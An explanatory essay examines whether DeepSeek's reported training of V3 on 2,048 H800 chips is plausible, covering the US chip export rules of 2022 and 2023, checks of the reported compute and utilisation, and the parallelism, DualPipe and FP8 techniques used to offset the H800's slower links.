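# DeepSeek's Training on Nvidia H800 Chips as Evidence about Export Controls

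## The H800, the rule behind it and what DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company, released a large language model called DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It let anyone download the trained model and reported training it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip from 2022 to 2024. Nvidia made the H800 for China because it could not ship the H100 there without a licence from the US government. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers this licence requirement as part of its export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools.

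In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as the leading American models it was compared with. Commentators therefore treated the episode as a test of the export controls, but they came to opposite conclusions. Most of the disagreement is about what the H800, a chip shaped by those controls, could and could not do.

### What a training chip does

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. Software splits the training text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each next token, and the training program measures the error and works backwards through the model to find how much each parameter should change. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. An AI chip, or GPU, does many multiplications and additions at once. An H100 can do almost 1,000 trillion a second at its peak on 16-bit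 numbers.

A single H800 still has far too little memory to train a model like V3, and would take far too long. V3 has 671 billion parameters, which fill 671 gigabytes when stored at one byte each, while an H800 holds 80 gigabytes. Training also requires storing a good deal of other data, such as the corrections to the parameters. DeepSeek reported that V3's entire training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. That would take about 318 years on a single H800.

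Engineers therefore divide the work, and every way of dividing it creates traffic between chips. They can give each group of chips its own copy of the model and different text, but the groups then have to combine their corrections before the next step. They can put successive layers of the model on different chips, which pass their results from one to the next. They can also split the arithmetic of a single layer across several chips. This method, called tensor parallelism, needs very fast links because the chips exchange data within every layer. A chip does no useful arithmetic while it waits for data, so a fast processor on a slow network can be poorly suited to training.

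The traffic runs over two different networks. V3's cluster had eight chips in each server, which makes 256 servers. Inside a server the chips exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own fast connection. Between servers the data travels over InfiniBand, a network of cables and switches that each server reaches through its network cards. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, give the speeds. NVLink on the H800 carries 200 gigabytes a second (GB/s) in each direction, of which about 160 is achievable in practice. Each InfiniBand card carries 50, or about 40 in practice, and there is one card per chip. So data moves roughly four times as fast inside a server as between servers. (Product sheets add the two directions together, so they list the H800's NVLink speed as 400 GB/s.)

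### Mixture of experts

V3's design also makes the links between chips matter more than usual. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides much of a layer into separate sub-networks called experts. A small routing component scores the experts for each token, and only those with the highest scores process it. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score. In V3, a layer of this kind has 256 routed experts, eight of which process any given token, and one shared expert that processes every token. As a result, only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters are active for each token.

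The arithmetic in training is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. According to Zhao and colleagues, training V3 took about 250 billion FLOP per token, about a tenth of the 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with fewer total parameters.

The drawback of this design is the traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread the routed experts over 64 chips in eight servers, with four experts on each chip, which is called expert parallelism. A token's eight experts are mostly on other chips, often in other servers, so the chips have to send the token out, collect the results, and do the same at the next layer. At that point a token is a list of about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back, so a round trip to one expert moves about 21 kilobytes. Training V3 repeated this process for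 14.8 trillion tokens.

### The October 2022 rule

BIS announced its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, and the provisions relevant to the H800 took effect two weeks later. BIS said the controls were meant to limit China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and for surveillance. It would review most licence applications with a presumption of denial.

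The rule defined the chips it covered by two measurements, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached the threshold on both. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) sets them out, they were:

- **Links:** a total transfer rate to and from other chips, memory excluded, of 600 GB/s or more, counting both directions.
- **Processing:** a score of 4,800 or more, where the score is the bit length of an operation multiplied by the number of operations per second, in trillions.

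A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 16 × 300 = 4,800, which just reaches the processing threshold. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second gets the same score. If a chip handles several number formats, its highest score counts. The fastest version of the H100 scores about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

Regulators presumably included link speed because chips that cannot exchange data quickly are hard to combine into the large clusters that AI training needs. But the rule applied only to chips that met both the arithmetic and link thresholds, so it did not cover a chip with links below 600 GB/s, however fast the chip was at arithmetic.

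That gap in the rule allowed Nvidia to export the H800. Both the H100 and the H800 come as a plug-in PCIe card or a faster module called SXM. DeepSeek used the SXM version of the H800. In the table, the H100 specifications come from Nvidia, the H800 card specifications from the server maker Lenovo, and the NVLink figures for the SXM module from Zhao and colleagues.

| Specification | H100 | H800 |
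| --- | --- | --- |
| NVLink, SXM module | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| NVLink, PCIe card | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| 64-bit arithmetic (FP64), PCIe card | 26 trillion/s | 0.8 trillion/s |
| 16-bit arithmetic (BF16), PCIe card | 1,513 trillion/s | 1,513 trillion/s |
| 8-bit arithmetic (FP8), PCIe card | 3,026 trillion/s | 3,026 trillion/s |
| Memory, PCIe card | 80 GB | 80 GB |

(The 16-bit and 8-bit figures are Nvidia's headline numbers, which assume that the chip can skip over zeros. The BIS score leaves that shortcut out, which halves them.)

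The rule's 600 GB/s threshold applied to the sum of "all inputs and outputs", which helps explain why Nvidia cut NVLink to 400 GB/s. These chips also have a 128 GB/s PCIe connection to the rest of the server, for a total of 528 GB/s. InfiniBand traffic does not run over NVLink, so the cut did not directly slow the network between servers. Zhao and colleagues describe the eight InfiniBand cards in each server as compensation for the lost NVLink bandwidth.

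These two thresholds don't easily explain the cut in 64-bit arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to regulatory compliance too, but the cut doesn't lower the chip's processing score, because only the highest score counts and the 8-bit and 16-bit scores are higher. The more likely reason is a separate part of the same rule that restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers, since scientific simulation relies on 64-bit numbers. AI training hardly uses them, so for DeepSeek's purposes the H800 was an H100 with less than half the NVLink speed.

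Chinese buyers could not legally obtain the H100 without a licence. Lenovo's product guide *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H100 PCIe Gen5 GPU* lists the H100 as unavailable in China, Hong Kong and Macau, and lists the H800 as its replacement there.

### The October 2023 rule

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap by removing "interconnect bandwidth" as a test, a change it announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). Analysts at CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, point out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around this measurement. BIS wrote in the rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that it made the change because it had learned that chips outside the 2022 definition could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

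Once link speed was no longer part of the test, a processing score of 4,800 or more was enough to require a licence. The H800 had the same processing power as the H100, so the new rule covered it immediately. Licence applications again faced a presumption of denial, which in practice amounted to a ban.

BIS also added a measure called performance density, the processing score divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. It wanted to stop buyers from getting round the threshold with a larger number of smaller chips. For chips meant for data centres, the 2023 rule works like this:

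- **Licence required:** a score of 4,800 or more, or a score of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more.
- **Advance notice to BIS required:** a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a score of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. BIS then has 25 days to decide whether the sale may go ahead without a licence.

The new thresholds took effect on 17 November 2023. For almost 13 months between the two rules, the chip definition did not cover the H800, and Nvidia had the chip ready in time to sell it to Chinese customers in quantity. Because export controls govern shipments and transfers, a Chinese company that had lawfully bought H800s before the deadline could keep training models with them afterwards, so the use of H800s for a model released in December 2024 is not in itself a sign that anyone broke the law.

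### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek reported its figures in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, using a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Pre-training, the main phase, took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or less than two months on that cluster. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours and the final tuning took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million.

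The total covers only the final training run, which produced the released model. DeepSeek said that it excludes earlier research and experiments. The widely quoted cost of about $5.6 million excludes them too.

DeepSeek reported that V3 beat every other open model in its comparison and came close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. V3 scored 88.5 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 59.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It trailed both American models on factual knowledge in English. Outsiders could download V3 and test such claims, but they could not inspect the cluster, so the hardware figures depend on DeepSeek's own account and whatever consistency checks others can make. Zhao and colleagues repeated the figure of 2,048 chips in 2025, but they are DeepSeek employees, so their paper does not independently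 confirm it.

### The reaction and the three readings

The stock market reacted a month later, after DeepSeek had followed V3 with R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by close to $600 billion. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* described this as the largest one-day loss in US history and attributed it to worries about increased competition. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, also named DeepSeek as the cause of a wider sell-off in technology stocks. The fall reflects investors' fears about Nvidia's profits and is poor evidence about export controls either way.

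In Washington and among AI researchers the argument was about policy, and three readings of the episode emerged.

One interpretation is that the controls failed, because the United States tried to keep China from training leading AI models and a Chinese company trained one anyway. It would support this view if V3 was as good as reported, if the H800 was nearly as useful as an H100 for training it, or if DeepSeek got hold of chips the rules were supposed to keep from it.

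Others argue that the controls strengthened the Chinese industry they were meant to slow, because DeepSeek's engineers, denied the best chips, had to learn to get more out of weaker ones. This causal claim is stronger if DeepSeek's methods address specific weaknesses of the H800, if DeepSeek adopted them only after the restrictions applied, and if laboratories with unrestricted chips were not becoming efficient at a similar pace.

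On the third reading, the controls still limited how much computing China could do. A single efficient training run uses a small part of the computing an AI company needs, so a shortage would show up elsewhere, as fewer experiments, later models or too little capacity to serve users. To judge this reading, we need to know how DeepSeek's compute holdings (all the chips it owns or can use) compare with those of its American rivals, and whether it wanted more chips than it could get. Zhao and colleagues give one sign that it did. They write that V3's network design could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over two thousand.

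The readings are compatible. The 2022 rule could have let through a chip that was too good while the controls as a whole still limited how many chips China could buy.

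## Checking whether 2,048 H800s could have trained V3

Outsiders can check whether DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other and whether the chips were fast enough to train the model in the reported time. Pre-training took 2.664 million of the 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 96%, so most of the checking concerns that phase.

Anyone who downloads V3 can count its parameters and read off the sizes of its layers. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, multiplies 58 layers by 256 experts by 3 tables of 2,048 × 7,168 numbers to get about 654 billion parameters in the routed experts, nearly all of V3's 671 billion. Nobody can count the training tokens or the chips directly from the downloaded model, but Epoch AI considers the reported 14.8 trillion tokens reasonable for a model of this scale.

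### Checking by throughput

The simplest test uses speed. Zhao and colleagues report that the 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate:

- 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 272.8 billion tokens a day = 54.25 days
- 54.25 days × 24 hours = 1,302 hours
- 1,302 hours × 2,048 chips = 2.667 million GPU-hours

This is within about 0.1% of the reported 2.664 million. The daily rate also agrees with details DeepSeek published earlier. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, each training step for most of the run processed 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 62.9 million tokens. Zhao and colleagues give 19.926 seconds per step, which makes 4,336 steps a day and again about 272.8 billion tokens a day.

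The match is weaker evidence than it looks. DeepSeek reported 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and 180,000 × 14.8 is exactly 2,664,000, so it probably multiplied a typical speed by the number of tokens instead of adding up logged hours. If so, the throughput check only compares two statements of the same steady speed. A real run also loses time to hardware failures and restarts, and V3's probably ran less efficiently during the first 469 billion tokens, while DeepSeek was still increasing the batch size. The true total may therefore be a little higher than 2.664 million GPU-hours. Instability probably didn't add much, since DeepSeek said it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model.

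### Checking by arithmetic

Consistent figures could still be consistently wrong, so the next thing to check is whether an H800 can work that fast. This means comparing the arithmetic V3 needs, about 250 billion FLOP per token, with the arithmetic the chip can do:

- 250 billion FLOP × 14.8 trillion tokens = 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- 2.664 million GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds = 9.59 × 10⁹ GPU-seconds
- 3.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.59 × 10⁹ = 386 trillion FLOP per second per chip
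- 386 trillion ÷ 989 trillion = 39%

The 989 trillion FLOP per second is the chip's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, without the speedup from skipping zeros. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* uses this value for the H800, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses it for the H100. The final percentage is the run's model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of peak speed that becomes useful work on the model. The calculation reproduces the 385 trillion FLOP per second and 38.94% that Zhao and colleagues published.

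Pre-training would take at least 519,000 GPU-hours, even if the H800s ran constantly at their peak 8-bit speed of about 1,979 trillion FLOP per second. The reported figure is about five times that, so the claim doesn't require the chips to exceed their peak speed.

### Rebuilding the FLOP count

The 250 billion is DeepSeek's own number, but an outsider can get close to it from the published model. The usual rule of thumb for training is 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working backwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, because the program calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs as well as on its parameters. For V3 the rule gives:

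- 6 × 37 billion = 222 billion FLOP per token
- 222 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- 3.29 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.59 × 10⁹ GPU-seconds = 343 trillion FLOP per second per chip
- 343 trillion ÷ 989 trillion = 35%

This is lower because the rule counts only calculations that use parameters. It leaves out part of attention, the operation in which the model compares each token with the earlier tokens in the same text. The comparisons multiply numbers computed from the tokens by each other, without using any parameters.

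The missing part can be calculated from V3's dimensions. V3 has 61 layers, each with 128 attention heads that compare tokens in parallel. To compare a token with one earlier token, a head does 192 multiplications to score the match and 128 to collect the result, each with an addition.

- 61 layers × 128 heads × (192 + 128) × 2 = 5.0 million FLOP per earlier token
- 5.0 million × 2,048 earlier tokens (the average in a 4,096-token sequence) = 10.2 billion FLOP
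- 10.2 billion × 3, to include the backward pass = 31 billion FLOP per token

Adding this to 222 billion gives 253 billion, about 1% above DeepSeek's figure.

The same method can test the second-largest item in DeepSeek's total, the 119,000 GPU-hours for training V3 on longer texts. DeepSeek did this in two stages of 1,000 steps, first with sequences of about 32,000 tokens and then with 128,000. Each step still covered 62.9 million tokens, but attention needed about 246 billion FLOP per token in the first stage and 982 billion in the second. The two stages together come to 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, which over 119,000 GPU-hours is 246 trillion FLOP per second per chip, or 25% of peak. A lower figure makes sense because attention was nearly three quarters of the arithmetic in these stages, and DeepSeek kept attention in 16-bit or higher precision, where the chip is slower.

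### How the method of counting changes the answer

Utilisation figures calculated from the same 2.664 million GPU-hours can differ greatly depending on which parameters are counted, how attention is counted, and which peak speed is used as the denominator.

| What is counted | FLOP per token | FLOP per second per chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of FP8 peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active parameters only | 222 billion | 343 trillion | 34.6% | 17.3% |
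| Plus attention to earlier tokens | 250 billion | 386 trillion | 39.0% | 19.5% |
| Plus attention to all tokens | 280 billion | 432 trillion | 43.7% | 21.8% |
| All 671 billion parameters | 4,026 billion | 6,213 trillion | 628% | 314% |

Counting all the parameters is the most serious mistake, because only the active ones do any arithmetic for a given token. Counting them all would imply that each chip ran at six times its 16-bit peak, and DeepSeek's claim would look like an obvious lie. At 39% utilisation, a run with that much arithmetic would need about 43 million GPU-hours, or 33,000 chips for the same 54 days. In Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), the work per token is likewise roughly 6 × active parameters, while the memory needed grows with total parameters.

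How to count attention is mostly a matter of convention. During training, a language model can use only earlier tokens to predict the next one, so half of the possible comparisons between tokens are useless. Efficient attention software skips them, but an older convention counts them anyway. Zhao and colleagues report 38.94% without these comparisons and 43.73% with them. Comparing one run's higher figure with another run's lower one would make the first seem about 12% more efficient even if the hardware performed the same.

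The chip's FP8 peak is twice its 16-bit peak, so measuring against it halves the calculated utilisation. DeepSeek ran most of V3's large multiplications in FP8 but kept attention and some smaller parts in 16-bit or higher, so neither peak applies to the whole computation. If all the parameter arithmetic ran at the FP8 peak and attention at the 16-bit peak, a chip would need about 0.14 milliseconds per token. Each chip actually took 0.65 milliseconds, so overall utilisation was roughly 22%.

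Epoch AI's early estimate of about 23% uses the same GPU-hours as DeepSeek's 39% but a different calculation. Epoch AI used the rule of thumb and divided by an FP8 peak of about 1,500 trillion operations a second, which assumed the slower PCIe card. With the peak of the SXM modules that DeepSeek used, Epoch AI's method gives 17%.

Dividing by the 16-bit peak is more useful for comparing runs, because 8-bit arithmetic rarely doubles the speed of a whole run. On the newer GB200 system, Nvidia's engineers trained V3 only 22% faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. Mixing the two conventions leads to errors. Someone who applies 39% to the FP8 peak will expect the run to take 1.33 million GPU-hours, which is half the reported number.

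### What outsiders found

In *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), the University of Virginia's National Security Data and Policy Institute could not confirm that DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s. It calculated that DeepSeek's training methods would allow the reported efficiency on that hardware, and it had no technical evidence that the company had got around the export controls. The short assessment provides an independent opinion, but others cannot check the calculation because the working is not included.

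Ben Thompson, who writes the business and technology newsletter Stratechery, made a rougher calculation in January 2025. Thompson assumed 333 billion FLOP per token, a third more than DeepSeek's count, and a combined FP8 peak of 3.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for the cluster. At that speed, the run would take about 14 days. Thompson judged the reported time, which is roughly four times as long, to be sufficient.

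These calculations still assume that real software can reach the necessary utilisation. The main reason to doubt this is the traffic between chips. Epoch AI estimated that sending every token to its eight experts over InfiniBand in 16-bit form would move 10²⁰ bytes across the whole run, which would take more than 11 days at 50 GB/s per chip. This covers only the outward trip in the forward pass. Epoch AI estimated that with the return trips and the backward pass, the traffic alone could easily take longer than the 55 days of training. So V3's training was feasible only if DeepSeek could cut the traffic or carry it out while the chips were calculating, and DeepSeek reported doing both.

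Measured speeds on similar hardware are better evidence that this can work. Nvidia's engineers ran V3 on 1,024 H100s in FP8 and reached 1,412 tokens per second per chip, compared with DeepSeek's 1,542. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, reports training a 671-billion-parameter model on Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H800. Training ran at 1,157 tokens per second per chip with ordinary FP8, and at 1,302 after some of the stored data and traffic was compressed to four bits.

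| Source of the speed | Chips | Tokens per second per chip | GPU-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | H800 | 1,542 | 2.67 million |
| *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* | H100 | 1,412 | 2.91 million |
| Zhang and colleagues, with 4-bit compression | Hopper | 1,302 | 3.16 million |
| Zhang and colleagues, FP8 only | Hopper | 1,157 | 3.55 million |

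Neither group matched DeepSeek's speed, even though Nvidia used a better chip. This counts slightly against DeepSeek's claim, but the gap to Nvidia's result is only 9%. Nvidia's engineers say their settings are the best they found but may not be the best possible, whereas DeepSeek designed its model and training software together for one cluster. On the other hand, Nvidia's test forced tokens to spread evenly over the experts, which makes training easier than it is with a real, uneven load. The test also used DeepSeek's published communication software, so Nvidia measured the speed independently but used partly the same method. Even the slowest of these speeds would raise the pre-training total by only a third, which is far too little to turn a 2,000-chip run into a 10,000-chip one.

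### Comparing V3 with other large runs

A utilisation of 39% is good for a mixture-of-experts model but not suspiciously high. Nvidia's engineers report training V3 on H100s at 368 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, which is 37% of the 16-bit peak. They count about 261 billion FLOP per token, and using DeepSeek's count of 250 billion would lower the utilisation to 36%. They also trained Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a smaller mixture-of-experts model, on 256 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and reached 320 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, or 32% of the peak.

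Smaller training runs can achieve much higher utilization. *Deep Ignorance* reports 56% on 128 H100s, in a run of about 15,600 GPU-hours. V3 had to spread each layer's experts over eight servers, so its utilization should be lower.

In its later work on training costs, Epoch AI assumes that pre-training reaches between 15% and 35% of peak. V3's utilisation is at the top of that range when calculated with the rule of thumb and the 16-bit peak, and close to the bottom with the FP8 peak, which Epoch AI uses when a developer says it trained in FP8. These comparisons are inexact. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) covers mixture-of-experts runs on up to 512 newer Nvidia chips and also measures utilisation against the 16-bit peak. It says that differences in chips, networks, models and software rule out a like-for-like comparison.

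### Why the same test would pass H100s

The calculations make it plausible that 2,048 H800s trained V3 in about 54 days, but they can't show that DeepSeek used these chips. The arithmetic is the same for H100s, which have the same peak speed, and their faster links would make the claimed speed easier to reach.

The number of chips can't be worked out from GPU-hours either, since 4,096 chips running for 27 days use as many as 2,048 running for 54. The test can only rule out a total that is too low to be possible. If the run had taken twice the reported hours, utilisation would have been about 20% of the 16-bit peak, which would also have been believable. But the independent measurements show that other engineers can get close to DeepSeek's speed, so unreported GPU-hours aren't needed to explain the result.

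The National Security Data and Policy Institute saw this as a general problem for enforcement, because it is hard to tell from a finished model what hardware trained it. A laboratory could buy H800s, rewrite DeepSeek's software and measure the speed, but the institute considered this slow and expensive. Even a successful test would only show again that H800s could have trained V3. The institute suggested looking at secondary clues instead, such as a company's power consumption, materials and staffing.

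Thompson argued that the design of V3's training shows that DeepSeek used H800s. An H800 has 132 processor cores, called streaming multiprocessors, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of them to manage communication between chips. To control them closely, its engineers used PTX, a low-level instruction language for Nvidia chips that is much harder to use than Nvidia's usual tools. In Thompson's view, this degree of optimisation "only makes sense if you are using H800s". With H100s, DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster with fewer optimisations, which would have been easier.

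This is reasonable evidence about what DeepSeek's engineers were designing for, since they had little reason to spend months on saving bandwidth if they had plenty of it. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues say they avoided tensor parallelism in training because the H800's NVLink was too slow for it, while Nvidia's engineers used some on their H100s.

But Thompson's "only" is too strong. Much of the traffic in V3's training goes between servers over InfiniBand, where H100 clusters face the same bottleneck. Nvidia's engineers found that with standard software, this traffic would take nearly half of each training step on H100s. To address this, they used DeepSeek's own communication software and overlapped the transfers with calculation. So at least some of the work that Thompson took as a sign of H800s is also worth doing on H100s.

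Software written for H800s would also run on H100s, so the design can't establish which chips DeepSeek used for the final run. V3's published weights can't establish this either, because an analysis that matches them to Hopper hardware would not show whether the chips were H800s or H100s. Even if DeepSeek trained V3 on exactly the chips it named, it could have used restricted ones for other work.

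## Measuring what the slower links cost and how DeepSeek made up for them

For AI training, an H800 is an H100 with slower NVLink, so its handicap in training V3 depends on how much time the chips spent waiting for NVLink. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a broader communication problem, saying that spreading the experts over several servers made communication take about as long as computation. Chips that did the two in turn would have spent about half their time waiting for data.

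A single expert's work shows where this ratio comes from. An expert has 44 million parameters, so processing one token takes about 88 million FLOP in the forward pass, or 0.23 microseconds at V3's average training speed. Sending the token to the expert and returning the result moves about 21 kilobytes, which takes 0.43 microseconds at InfiniBand's 50 GB/s, nearly twice as long as the computation. Attention and the shared expert add computation without this traffic, which brings the two times closer together.

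### Doing without tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism suits the H800 least. When eight chips split a layer's arithmetic, each ends up with partial results, and the chips have to add these together before they can continue. This happens about twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. The cost can be estimated for a dense model with the same width, depth and active parameters as V3, processing 4,096 tokens on eight chips:

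- 4,096 tokens × 7,168 numbers × 2 bytes = 58.7 MB of partial results
- each chip sends 1.75 times that amount per exchange, or 103 MB
- 61 layers × 4 exchanges × 103 MB = 25 GB
- 25 GB takes 157 milliseconds (ms) at the H800's practical NVLink speed of 160 GB/s
- 25 GB takes 70 ms on an H100, if its NVLink also reaches 80% of its rated speed
- the arithmetic takes 332 ms at V3's average speed per chip

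If none of the traffic overlaps with arithmetic, the H800s take about 22% longer than the H100s. The gap falls to about 12% when the layers are twice as wide, because arithmetic grows faster than traffic as layers get wider.

DeepSeek avoided this slowdown by not using tensor parallelism in training. This left less memory free on each chip, because tensor parallelism also divides the model's data among chips. To save memory, DeepSeek recalculated some intermediate results during the backward pass instead of storing them, stored others in 8-bit form, and kept a running average of the parameters in the server's ordinary memory.

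A mixture-of-experts model loses little by giving up tensor parallelism. V3's experts are already small, and splitting them further would leave each chip with pieces of work too small to run efficiently. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, Nvidia's engineers also kept the experts whole on their H100s and used two-way tensor parallelism only for the rest of the model. By the same estimate, that arrangement would add about 3.4% to the computing time on H800s and 1.5% on H100s, a difference of about 2%.

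### Pipeline stages and expert groups

DeepSeek also used pipeline parallelism, dividing the model's 61 layers into 16 consecutive stages of about four layers each and the 2,048 chips into 16 matching groups of 128. Within each group, it used expert parallelism to spread the experts over 64 chips, so each group held two complete sets of its experts, which worked on different text.

Both divisions address the memory shortage, since an 80 GB chip can hold only a small part of V3. The pipeline also creates little traffic, because a token's numbers move to the next stage about once every four layers, whereas tensor parallelism would need about four exchanges in every layer. Expert parallelism causes the heavy traffic behind the 1:1 ratio.

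An H100 has the same 80 GB of memory, so it needs much the same arrangement. Nvidia's engineers used eight pipeline stages and also spread the experts over 64 chips.

### DualPipe

A pipeline also adds some waiting. The training software splits each batch of text into micro-batches so that all the stages can work at once. But the last stage sits idle until the first micro-batch reaches it, and chips run out of work at the end of the step. Engineers call this idle time the pipeline bubble.

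DeepSeek designed a schedule called DualPipe to reduce the bubble and hide the traffic between experts. DualPipe divides the work of each stage into computing attention, sending tokens to the experts, running the experts, and collecting the results. It pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another, so that the chip can compute for one while tokens from the other are travelling.

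In the backward pass, each stage does two calculations. The first is for the stage's inputs, and the previous stage needs the result before it can continue. The second works out the corrections to the stage's own parameters. No other stage needs those corrections, so a chip can calculate them when it would otherwise be idle.

DeepSeek compared DualPipe with two earlier schedules. 1F1B alternates one forward and one backward pass, and ZB1P also uses the parameter corrections to fill gaps. The formulas for the bubble use these quantities:

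- **PP:** the number of pipeline stages
- **F:** the time for one forward pass through a stage
- **B:** the time for one full backward pass through a stage
- **W:** the part of B spent on parameter corrections
- **F&B:** the time for a forward and a backward pass that overlap

The examples in the table assume 16 stages, with one unit of arithmetic in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one of which is for parameter corrections. The last column adds one unit of communication to each pass. DualPipe hides this communication completely when it pairs the passes.

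| Schedule | Bubble | Example without communication | Example with communication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1F1B | (PP − 1)(F + B) | 45 | 75 |
| ZB1P | (PP − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 15 | 45 |
| DualPipe | (PP/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W) | 14 | 21 |

Without communication, DualPipe is hardly better than ZB1P. Its advantage comes from hiding traffic.

Zhao and colleagues report that the real schedule still left a bubble of 2.06 seconds in each 19.93-second training step, or about 10% idle time. Paired forward and backward passes took 13.95 seconds, or 70%. Most of the rest went to unpaired passes near the start and end of the step, when the chip has less work to overlap with the traffic.

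DualPipe also feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends, hence the "dual". The first and last groups of chips therefore hold the same layers, as do the second and second-last, so the cluster stores every parameter twice. Qi, Wan and colleagues (2025) showed in *DualPipe could be better without the Dual* that the second copy is unnecessary. The schedule consists of two mirrored halves, so they kept one half and sent each micro-batch down the line of chips and back. With 16 groups of chips, this raises the multiplier in the bubble formula only from 7 to 7.5. The traffic between stages doubles, but it is small compared with the traffic between experts. DeepSeek added this version to its published code as DualPipeV.

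Qi and colleagues also found that part of the bubble comes from pairing forward and backward passes to hide expert traffic. Without that traffic, they could separate the passes and remove the bubble entirely. Communication therefore indirectly causes some of the 10%.

The pairing works well outside DeepSeek. Nvidia's engineers added it to an ordinary one-directional schedule for V3 on H100s. The pairing hid 93% of the expert traffic and cut the share of each step lost to that traffic from 30–40% to less than 5%.

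### Sending tokens in 8-bit form

DeepSeek also reduced traffic by converting each token's numbers from 16-bit to 8-bit form (FP8) before sending them to the experts, which halved the outgoing data. The results came back in 16-bit form because adding them up requires more accuracy, so the round trip used 25% less data overall.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to compress the data on the return trip, using a logarithmic number format. In tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, a 10-bit version was about as accurate as 16-bit numbers. But converting the numbers would have added an overhead of 50–100% when combined with the sending code, so DeepSeek didn't use the format.

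DeepSeek used the same 8-bit format for most of V3's large multiplications, where accuracy is hard to maintain. An 8-bit number has at most 256 possible values. Software scales a table of numbers to fit the format's range, and a single very large number can force a scale so wide that the small ones lose most of their precision. DeepSeek limited this loss by using a separate scale for each group of 128 numbers in a token and each block of 128 × 128 parameters.

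A second source of error is that Hopper chips keep only about 14 bits of the running total when they add up products of 8-bit numbers. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. To reduce this error, DeepSeek's engineers moved the partial totals into more precise 32-bit storage after every 128 products.

DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models, with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, each trained on roughly a trillion tokens. The training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training. DeepSeek considers this within the random variation between runs. It did not train a full-size V3 in 16-bit form for comparison, which would have been very expensive, so the tests support using the method for V3 but do not directly measure its effect on that model.

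FP8 is also useful on chips with faster NVLink. Nvidia's engineers put its overall speedup at 10–25% for large mixture-of-experts models on various chips. On their H100s, FP8 also freed the memory they needed to overlap communication with computation.

### The communication code and the network cards

Moving the tokens takes up some of the chip's processor cores. DeepSeek's communication code, later published as DeepEP, ran on 20 of the H800's streaming multiprocessors (SMs), or 15% of the total. These cores passed data between InfiniBand and NVLink, copied it into the right places in memory, added up the experts' results and converted number formats. DeepSeek wrote some of the code in the low-level PTX language to keep these tasks from disturbing the cores doing the calculations.

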